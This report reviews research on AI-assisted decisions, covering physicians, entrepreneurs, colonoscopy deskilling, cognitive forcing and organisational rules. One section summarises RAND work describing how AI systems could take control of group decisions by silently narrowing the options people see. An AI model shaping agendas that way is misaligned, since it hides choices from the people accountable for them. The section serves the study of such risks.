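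| What the AI showed | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who were shown a single AI recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did clearly better than physicians who were shown options to avoid. But no kind of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over having none. The comparison with always following the AI was exploratory and used cases the researchers had picked for their difficulty, so it doesn't show that physicians would beat this AI on ordinary patients.

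Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation chose that exact plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase was about as large when the recommendation was poor as when it was good, so physicians who copied the plan weren't being selective.

Physicians with AI advice were more selective about plans that differed from the AI's by one step, such as the same amount of fluid with an extra drug. When the advice was good, they chose these plans less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they seemed to choose them more often (38.8% against 25.5%), although that increase on its own could be due to chance. With poor advice, these plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans that differed more from the AI's.

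The usual measures of reliance count advice as either accepted or rejected, so they would miss a physician who keeps the AI's fluids but changes its drugs. Accepting only part of the advice may also help explain why these physicians coped better with a poor recommendation than the laboratory volunteers who usually repeated a chatbot's wrong answers. A treatment plan or a plan to launch a coffee machine can be partly right, whereas a puzzle answer is either right or wrong. The physicians were also experts, unlike most of the volunteers.

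The physicians who saw several options gained nothing measurable from them. Some were confused when the AI presented conflicting suggestions with similar confidence. A few of those who saw a single recommendation wrote that it made them think harder about the patient. One recommendation may be easier to argue with than several, and the same might be true of reports given to a manager. But the difference between one recommendation and several options was small enough to be due to chance, and only seven physicians in the whole study mentioned thinking harder.

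### Business advice by WhatsApp

Researchers can measure a small business's profit instead of asking experts what the owner should have done. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. To see whether owners would ask for AI advice as well as what they did with it, the researchers gave one group a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that they could question whenever they liked. A comparison group got a standard business guide.

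On average, access to the adviser made no clear difference to revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial did just over 20% better with it, and those that had been doing badly did about 10% worse. The figures were about 15% and 8% in a later revision of the paper. In many workplace studies, by contrast, AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers.

In the 2023 paper, the researchers argued that although both groups asked for advice, the weaker businesses did worse because they asked about harder problems. A shop that is losing money needs to know how to survive, which is a harder question than how to word an advertisement. The researchers based this explanation on reading the messages afterwards. They assigned access to the adviser at random, but not the questions, so struggling owners may have done worse for other reasons. For example, they may have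 been less able to tell which suggestions suited their business, or have had less money to recover from a bad one.

Nobody knows what a particular shop would have earned without the adviser, but the trial's comparison group shows what similar shops earned on average. The trial can't show which piece of advice caused the harm. It also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A current model would probably give better answers to hard questions, but the owner would still have to choose which ones to act on, and a new trial would be needed to show whether the weaker businesses still do worse with the adviser.

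### When people use the same tool every day

A person may use a tool differently after a year than on the first day. She might learn when to trust it, stop checking its advice, or get so tired of its alerts that she ignores them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 addressed such changes.

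They separate four effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors who have never used a tool get 70% of cases right.

| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the tool, against never having it | 78% − 70% = +8 |
| Habituation | Long-term use, against first use | 73% − 78% = −5 |
| Global | Long-term use, against never having it | 73% − 70% = +3 |
| Skilling | Losing the tool after long use, against never having it | 66% − 70% = −4 |

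The global effect is always the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. In this example, a one-day trial would show a gain of 8 points, but a hospital that adopted the tool permanently would gain only 3. The skilling effect in the last row is negative because the doctors have become worse at working without the tool, but it could be positive if the tool had taught them something.

In many trials, including the one in Dane County, the same person sees the advice on some cases and not on others. This can give the wrong answer if using the tool changes how people decide without it. Suppose that seeing the tool on half their cases changed the doctors as much as the table shows. The trial would then compare 73% with 66% and report a gain of 7 points, more than twice the true global effect. A trial could also understate how much a score helped if a judge learned from it which facts matter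 and used that knowledge at every hearing. Imai's team looked for effects like these in Dane County and found none, but said their test might have been too weak to detect them.

Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people instead of cases. Some people would always have the tool, some would never have it, some would start using it on different dates, and the rest would start with it and lose it on different dates. On any given day, researchers could then compare new users, experienced users, people who had just lost the tool and people who had never had it. But each comparison would rest on fewer people, so the estimates would be less precise.

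The sepsis experiment typically took physicians 18 minutes, so it can't show what they would do after a year with the same AI. The court data cover much longer periods. Virginia's judges appeared to use the score less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges didn't find it useful. But the courts' scores were simple checklists that stayed much the same for years. Wang and Baiocchi also assume in their design that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial, whereas companies now replace their AI models every few months.

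## Does handing over analysis weaken people's own judgement?

One way to test whether AI has weakened someone's judgement is to see how well they decide without it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender, the people who repeated a chatbot's wrong answers might still have been able to solve the puzzles themselves. A manager who has only let an AI system list her options and aims can go back to listing them herself tomorrow, but if she has lost the skill of weighing them, she will need practice to get it back.

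### Who sets out the options?

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, describes how groups of people could lose control of their decisions to AI. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. The model's basic unit is a decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

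Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote. Any three members who agree can decide the outcome, which makes them a decisive coalition. If AI systems hold two of the seats, every decisive coalition still includes a person, but if they hold three, they can win without any people. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who is in them.

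They describe three ways for people to lose control. Organisations can remove people from decisions or give AI systems a vote. AI can also control the agenda, so people still make the final choice but an AI system shapes which alternatives reach them. Agenda control matters most for cheap analysis, because the manager's five reports have no vote. An AI system could cut six possible plans to two before a committee of five people voted, and a count of the votes would show nothing wrong. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux points out that people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out.

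The model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A firm whose owner makes every decision already fits that description, so it matters who is in the coalition and whether anyone can change it. A formal model can define the loss of control and suggest how to measure it, but only data from real organisations can show that the loss is happening.

An AI system can also leave out an aim. In the first launch example, the manager was right to wait only because the firm would also lose its bank credit if the launch failed. If an AI system listed her aims and left out keeping that credit, she could weigh everything on the list correctly and still make the wrong choice.

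INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) summarises a study in which Jay Simon and Johannes Siebert tested how good such lists are. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 to list objectives for organisational and policy decisions. They then used nine criteria, such as completeness and redundancy, to compare these lists with those that professional decision analysts had drawn up in six published studies.

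Most of the AI's objectives were reasonable individually, but the lists left out some objectives and repeated others. Repetition matters because a manager whose list includes "high sales", "high revenue" and "strong market share" may count much the same benefit three times. The lists also mixed means, such as more advertising, with the ends they serve, such as profit, although the researchers had told the models not to. The lists became shorter and better organised when the researchers had the models reason step by step and revise their lists after a critique.

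Ralph Keeney, who pioneered the method behind the criteria, looked at two of the AI's lists. He thought both were better than most individuals could create, but neither was good enough for a proper decision analysis. So the AI may well improve the aims of a manager who has no decision analyst. The models are now old, and newer ones may leave out less. The study compared lists, so it doesn't show whether people who receive an AI's list stop thinking of aims for themselves.

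### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

The best-known evidence that skill fades comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer. Doctors usually measure the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on the examination date determined at random whether it was switched on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months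 after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The random dates don't help with this comparison, because every doctor had AI after the change and none had it before. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in unrecorded ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study also doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect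 how much they found.

Some of the details also fit badly with a general loss of skill. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Either the AI didn't make up for the skill they had lost, or something else lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. The detection rate fell by 15 percentage points for the five female doctors, while the 3-point fall for the fourteen men could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that those high starting rates could have been chance.

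*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

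| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the AI. After it was removed, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. But the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The phases also came in the same order for everyone, so the inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the end.

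Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People who expect to have AI help again soon may concentrate less without it, then recover once they know it isn't coming back. Budzyń and colleagues also suspected that the Polish doctors had become less motivated and less focused. Lost concentration would still be bad for patients, but it should be easier to restore than lost skill.

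Okumura and colleagues, a Japanese team, followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their performance on examinations done without AI. According to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved. The team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the Polish result as a "contested first signal", which seems fair. None of these studies compared doctors randomly assigned to use AI with doctors who never had it.

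### What people say about their own thinking

Researchers have asked office workers about their own thinking, because office work has no standard measure like a detection rate. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they used it for. For each task, people reported whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had made that thinking take more or less effort.

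People generally reported less effort with AI, especially when they were confident in it. Those more confident in the AI also reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more. People's effort also shifted from finding information and drafting to checking the AI's answers and fitting them to the task.

This survey can't show that AI makes people worse at thinking, though some commentators treat it as evidence of that. Lee and colleagues asked about effort, and a tool that saves effort may leave ability intact. They also surveyed people only once, so they couldn't measure whether anyone's ability had declined. They say people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, so they asked about visible signs of it, such as checking a source.

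The correlation with confidence could also have several explanations. Trusting the AI may lead people to think less. But people who dislike checking may choose to trust it, or people may trust it most on tasks where it has always been right and checking would waste time. Researchers can't tell from the finished work how much someone thought, because a person may think hard about an AI's draft before deciding to use it unchanged.

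To show a decline in people's judgement, researchers would have to test the same people without AI at least twice, some months apart, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it.

### People who never learned the skill

Randomised experiments come closer to such a test, though most cover hours rather than months. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports a series of experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but once it was removed they did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. But the tests came soon after a brief period of help, so they may have measured impatience that would wear off within a day.

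In a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted AI scored higher in practice than students with no AI, but lower later when they worked without it. Shen and Tamkin had 52 novice programmers learn an unfamiliar library, some with an AI assistant. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that those with the assistant understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, particularly if they used the assistant passively. They also weren't significantly faster.

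In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles could request help from a simulated AI assistant, and they asked more often when requests cost them less. Those who requested help did worse after the assistant was gone, but they had chosen to ask, so they may have been weaker to begin with. Later skill was more closely related to how much people still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked.

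These experiments mostly show that people learn less when AI does the work they would have learned from. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these experiments and a study that followed people checking claims over several weeks. In that study, people's accuracy on new claims straight after using AI fell from week to week, but the review concludes that the results don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

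If the harm falls mainly on learners, a firm could use AI for years without noticing any decline, because the people who check its reports learned their trade beforehand. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that this is already happening. It attributes today's gains mainly to experts who developed their judgement before AI, and says firms are hiring fewer of the junior staff who would have replaced them. It will take many years to find out whether the next generation judges worse.

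*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a mathematical model of a similar process across a whole community. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People who work out their own cases also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a manager who finds out why coffee machines sell badly in hard-water areas may tell her colleagues. If an AI system gives her an answer for her case, she has less reason to investigate, and general knowledge stops growing.

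According to a summary from MIT, moderately accurate AI can make people better off in this model, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off because they stop contributing to the shared stock of knowledge. This result assumes that only human effort adds to that stock. It would be weaker if an AI system could discover the hard-water problem and tell everyone.

### Can people judge what they can't make?

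The manager may not need to write pricing studies to recognise a bad one. Film critics judge camerawork without operating cameras, and wine critics rate wines they couldn't make. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sets out when people can judge work they don't do themselves.

The paper predicts that people's ability to evaluate will decline in some kinds of work but not in others, depending on two factors. The first is whether everything that determines quality is visible in the finished work. If it isn't, the evaluator also needs to know how somebody produced it. The second is whether she can learn what she needs from other people's work. She needs to practise doing the work herself only if she can't.

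Applied to the coffee-machine reports, the framework might give these answers:

| What the manager has to judge | Is it visible in the report? | How she could learn to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the study compare similar machines? | Yes | By practising on sample reports with known flaws |
| Did the analyst drop figures that didn't fit? | No | By reading a record of how the analyst did the work |
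| Was the forecaster's final adjustment sensible? | No | Perhaps only by making some forecasts herself |

The paper recommends similar remedies: training through simulation where quality is visible, and documenting the process where it isn't. If neither is feasible, people need to produce a modest amount of work themselves, enough to calibrate their judgement. These are predictions from a framework, and testing them would mean comparing evaluators who have produced such work with evaluators who haven't.

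The comparison with critics supports handing over the drafting, but not the judging. Critics may never make a film, but they practise judging by watching hundreds and forming an opinion of each. A manager who reads AI-written reports and decides for herself gets similar practice. If the AI also ranks the reports and recommends a launch, she practises neither drafting nor judging. Colonoscopy is closer to this second case, because spotting a growth is a judgement and the AI does part of it.

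### Can AI teach people to judge?

AI could also improve people's judgement by giving them more practice. The manager could write her own forecast and ask an AI system to criticise it, or work through fifty invented launches in a week and learn the result of each immediately.

In Bastani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, unrestricted AI harmed students' later scores, but another group used an AI tutor designed to guide their work and largely avoided this harm. This offers some support for the view that the effect depends on how people use AI as well as whether they use it. The tutor's success was modest, since students with no AI also avoided the harm.

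Studies that measure performance while people still have AI can't show that it taught them anything. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, those with generative AI did better on data-science tasks, but they still had it when their performance was measured. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but after they stopped using it, the adjusted figures showed no clear improvement over their starting rate. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues that also found a benefit while people used AI, but neither learning nor a loss of skill afterwards.

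Lee and colleagues mention early studies in which AI feedback improved students' writing, especially among weaker students. The Japanese doctors who improved over three years are another encouraging sign. AI probably can teach, but it seems to do so when somebody designs it to make people think, and most business tools are designed to reduce the thinking people have to do.

### Which decisions are most exposed?

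Losing a skill doesn't matter much unless someone will need it again. People might need it if the tool fails, if they have to check its work, or if a decision depends on aims the tool hasn't been given. The loss does least damage where people notice it soon. A shop manager who has become bad at ordering milk will find out within days, when the milk runs out or goes sour, and can start practising again.

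Detecting a decline in judgement can require records of many decisions. Suppose the coffee-machine manager used to get 80% of her launch decisions right and now gets 60% right without help, and that somebody can tell afterwards which were right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with an ordinary statistical test, her firm would need records of about 81 decisions from before it and 81 from after. At four launches a year, collecting them would take about 40 years. The Polish researchers compared 1,443 examinations, which were still too few to show which of the 19 doctors had got worse.

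Weakened judgement is therefore probably the greatest risk in rare, high-stakes decisions with slow feedback, such as whether to close a factory, buy a rival or evacuate a city. The people who make these decisions get few chances to notice that their judgement has weakened, and may find out only after a disaster. Bad framing is also hardest to notice in these decisions, because nobody sees what an omitted option would have achieved. None of these studies followed people making such decisions, so this is an inference.

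Handing routine decisions to AI can weaken people's judgement even about rare decisions, which they never had much practice at making. A chief executive may close only one factory in her career, but the judgement she brings to it comes from years of smaller decisions about prices, stock and staff. Firms are most likely to hand those smaller decisions to AI first. Lee and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automating routine work leaves people to handle the exceptions without the practice that would have prepared them.

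## Which designs and rules keep people in control of the decision?

The easiest safeguard is for people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. The coffee-machine manager might note "wait, 60% sure" before she opens any of the five reports. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It takes a few minutes, but she may then defend her own answer against good advice.

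### Making people think first

Recording one's own view is one kind of cognitive forcing, which adds a step at the moment of decision to interrupt a quick answer and make the person think. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether similar steps stop people from deferring to AI.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In three "forcing" designs, people either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. In two ordinary designs, they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

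| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. It also didn't improve their accuracy overall. Since the AI was wrong on about a quarter of the pictures, the averages imply that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. Compared with explanations, forcing seems to have gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right.

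On those figures, forcing people to stop and think raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that a firm with a good AI system shouldn't require that step for every answer. The firm should save it for decisions where following bad advice would do far more harm than rejecting good advice.

The evidence that users dislike forcing is mixed, though this is often given as its main drawback. Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But when people rated how much they wanted to use the system on a five-point scale, the average was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex. People who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the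 AI was wrong, which is the clearest sign of a trade-off. A firm that picks its tools by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with the ones that encourage the most deference.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding just the ingredient.

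The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer recording one's own answer to waiting 30 seconds. But recording it lets the firm later compare the manager's first answer, the advice and her final choice, and see whether the advice tends to help her.

### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that most AI decision support works like Bluster, an imagined friend who always announces an answer, even when unsure, and then defends it. He argues that it should work like Prudence, a friend who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. He calls this approach evaluative AI. Both friends have good judgement, but when Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

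The manager might ask such a system for the strongest evidence for and against launching now, then do the same for waiting and for a trial in one city. The system could help her narrow the options but wouldn't tell her which to choose. The approach is meant to counter fixation, where someone looks only for evidence that supports one answer. Miller draws on research showing that experienced people use intuition to pick out a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. A recommendation interrupts that process by directing their attention to the machine's option.

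He proposes this for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A manager with an hour until her deadline may not have that time.

The audience's vote shows which friend people would like, but not which one would help them decide better. Two experiments have tested which one helps more, with conflicting results. Both used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

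*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction with evidence for it, while others saw evidence about all three prices and no prediction. The second group scored better (0.27 against 0.29, where lower is better) and took no longer. Their answers matched the AI's wrong predictions 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the group that saw the predictions. But their answers also differed from its correct predictions more often, 24% of the time against 18%.

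The AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had then chosen the right price, following the AI less would increase the number of right answers only if the AI were wrong at least about a quarter of the time. The evidence can also mislead people. For one house it pointed strongly to the wrong price, and in a follow-up everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that price.

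In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age and education, and received more money for better estimates.

| What people got | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
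| A recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| A recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence, shown automatically | 0.185 | 56 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, although the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. All three groups with evidence were clearly slower than people without AI. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides for every stranger. When people described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the facts on average, while the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. This suggests the AI's evidence replaced some of the evaluative group's own thinking instead of prompting more of it.

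Both experiments gave ordinary people quick tasks, but Miller designed evaluative AI for accountable experts making important decisions, and it remains untested in that setting. A manager who asks a language model for the case for and against each of three options could also receive six essays, leaving her with more to read than before.

### Why explanations often fail

The usual remedy for deference is to show people an explanation of the AI's answer so that they can spot bad reasoning. Explanations didn't prevent deference in the experiment with meals, where people who saw them found the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. Every AI design in that experiment included an explanation, so the results can't show whether explanations made people defer more.

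Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Miller cites an experiment in which explanations with no useful content still made people overconfident. Others have found that explanations help, so Kornowicz calls the results mixed. The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues were also divided on this.

Effort may account for some of this variation. Kornowicz describes a theory in which people weigh the effort of studying an explanation against what they expect to gain. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, it makes sense to skip the check. An explanation should therefore help most when it makes mistakes quick to find. Telling the manager that a pricing study "gives substantial weight to competitors" helps her little. If the study links each price to the retailer's page and states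 whether it includes tax, she can find the missing tax in a minute.

### Choosing which signals to show

An AI system can influence a decision without recommending anything. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues watched 25 physicians think aloud about treatment for four patients with sepsis. The AI displays contained different combinations of eight kinds of cue, including unusual facts about the patient, predicted risks and what other clinicians had done in similar cases.

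For one patient, the displays all mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. Some physicians dropped their own plan when another cue showed that few clinicians had chosen it. One said, "Interesting... pretty much nobody did that."

Other cues prompted more thought. The AI flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan showed no current disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more evidence about her heart and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. Cues that listed the ordinary features of a case had no visible effect. It seems sensible for a display to show anomalies and leave out ordinary features. But Sivaraman and colleagues studied how the physicians reasoned and did not test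 whether they chose better treatments.

A business could apply the same idea by replacing the five reports with a single page that groups findings from the same source, explains why the remaining ones disagree, and puts first whatever could change the choice. If three demand forecasts all rely on one industry survey, the manager would see one forecast instead of three. The page is meant to reduce both overload and double counting. The drawback is that whoever writes it, person or machine, controls what the manager considers. She would need a way to open the original reports, and somebody would have to check a sample of pages against them. None of these experiments tests the whole design, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

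In an experiment, Quan and Chin (2026), *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested two ways of summarising. People revealed facts about two options one at a time and decided when to stop. An assistant built on GPT-4o-mini summarised people's own notes, giving either the gist or the details (which the researchers call verbatim feedback), and then asked what they still needed to know.

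In the main study of 54 people, those with the assistant chose the better option more often. Gist summaries helped more than verbatim ones when the facts came in random order. But they didn't clearly do more to help people know when to stop. Of the people with gist summaries, 44% stopped within the range the researchers considered best, compared with 42% of those with verbatim ones.

People also looked up more facts with the assistant. Each fact took 3 points off their score, and choosing the better option added 50. If the researchers' estimates are plain differences between the groups, people with the assistant looked up about nine more facts, losing 28 points, and were right 18 percentage points more often, gaining 9 points on average. These figures leave out a bonus for identifying the most important facts, but the extra searching may still have lost people more points than better choices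 gained them. The manager has the same problem with her fourth and fifth reports. People without the assistant had neither its summaries nor its questions, so the study can't show which of them helped.

The format of the analysis matters as well as the amount. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial managers the same factory data through either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts and tables. The managers did three tasks. The first and easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

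| Task | Accuracy, chatbot and dashboard | Seconds taken, chatbot and dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% and 86% | 81 and 118 |
| Middle | 87% and 83% | 209 and 181 |
| Hardest | 47% and 50% | 380 and 339 |

Managers were clearly faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard on the easiest task, but the chatbot's advantages shrank on the harder ones. Neither tool was reliably more accurate overall. Managers also found the chatbot less demanding. That gap narrowed too, but the estimates still favour the chatbot on the hardest task, even though it was no faster or more accurate there. So a tool can feel easier to use without helping people make better decisions. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice with the dashboard may explain some of the change. The chatbot also used GPT-4o, an old model, though a newer one would still show its answers one after another.

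Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two. The manager could ask a chatbot for last year's sales in one city, then compare her three options on a page that stays in view.

### Rules for commissioning and checking

Organisations need rules to stop people sending a manager reports she doesn't need, because a better screen design won't solve that problem. Most of the proposed rules are supported only by reasoning.

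| Rule | Failure it targets | Tested or reasoned? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ordering analysis, name the decision, its owner, its date and the finding that would change it | Reports that delay a choice or protect someone from blame | Reasoned | Discourages open-ended exploration |
| Make the sender answerable for checking | Writers who leave the work to readers | Reasoned: surveys describe the problem but don't test this remedy | The sender's time |
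| Log each decision and score it later | Hindsight, and mistakes that nobody learns from | Partly tested: bonuses with immediate feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzles | Record-keeping, and a long wait for results |
| Keep some practice without AI | Deskilling | Reasoned, from mixed evidence that skills fade | Slower or worse work on some cases |

The first rule turns the stopping rule into a form that someone can fill in quickly. A determined person could still invent a finding that would supposedly change her mind, but she has to write it down where colleagues can question it. Naming an owner matters because somebody must be able to end the argument, as somebody could in the fast-moving firms Eisenhardt studied. People sometimes need to explore before they know what the decision is, so a firm could set aside a fixed amount of time for that and exempt it from the rule.

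Under the second rule, the sender states what he checked and how, and his name stays on the report if it turns out to be wrong. He will check less if his boss gives him twenty minutes for a hundred pages, so the rule has to give him time to check and the right to send nothing. It should also let him write "I couldn't verify this" without penalty, or he will be tempted to hide his doubts.

A useful log entry records the options, the chosen one, the reasons, and a testable forecast. The manager has to write it before she knows the result. Suppose she gives the firm a 70% chance of selling 10,000 machines by March. If it does, her Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, her score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. One score is weak evidence of her judgement, and four launches a year won't produce many scores. She can learn sooner by also logging smaller forecasts, such as which retailers will reorder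 within a month.

For the last rule, the firm should choose the cases without AI at random. If staff choose them, they will probably pick the easy ones, and the results won't be comparable with ordinary work. In a milder version, staff finish their own analysis of those cases, then look at the AI's before deciding. The firm then loses less if they make a mistake. But people who know that help is coming may concentrate less, as the doctors in Poland perhaps did.

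### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose the coffee-machine firm needs 50,000 pumps. (All the figures are invented.) Its current supplier charges £10 per pump, and 2% of those pumps fail. A new supplier charges £8, but nobody at the firm knows how often the new pumps fail. Each failure costs the firm £60 in repairs.

The purchasing manager fills in the form before anyone orders a report. The decision is which supplier gets the contract, she is its owner, and she will sign on 30 June. To find what would change her choice, she works out the failure rate at which the saving disappears:

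2 = 60 × (*r* − 0.02), so *r* is about 5.3%

She should switch if she expects fewer than 5.3% of the new pumps to fail. She then records her own view before she looks at any advice. For simplicity, she considers two failure rates, 3% and 9%, and thinks them equally likely. Switching would save £70,000 at 3% and lose £110,000 at 9%, an average loss of £20,000, so for now she would stay with the current supplier.

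A colleague offers a forty-page AI-written review of the pump industry. She asks whether it could raise the chance that the new pumps are good above 61%, the point at which switching starts to pay. He admits that it contains no failure data, so she declines it. She orders a laboratory test of 200 pumps instead, which costs £6,000 including the delay. She decides in advance to switch if 10 or fewer fail. That rule would accept good pumps about 96% of the time and bad ones about 2.5% of the time, so the test is worth:

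0.5 × 0.96 × £70,000 − 0.5 × 0.025 × £110,000 = about £32,000

An analyst can still use AI here. He asks it for the best evidence for and against each supplier, and the answer includes a claim that only 1% of the new supplier's pumps fail. Because he is accountable for the figure, he traces it to the supplier's own brochure and removes it. He sends the decision-maker one page, noting that he has read both contracts himself but hasn't confirmed the delivery times. She calls two of the supplier's customers to ask about delivery.

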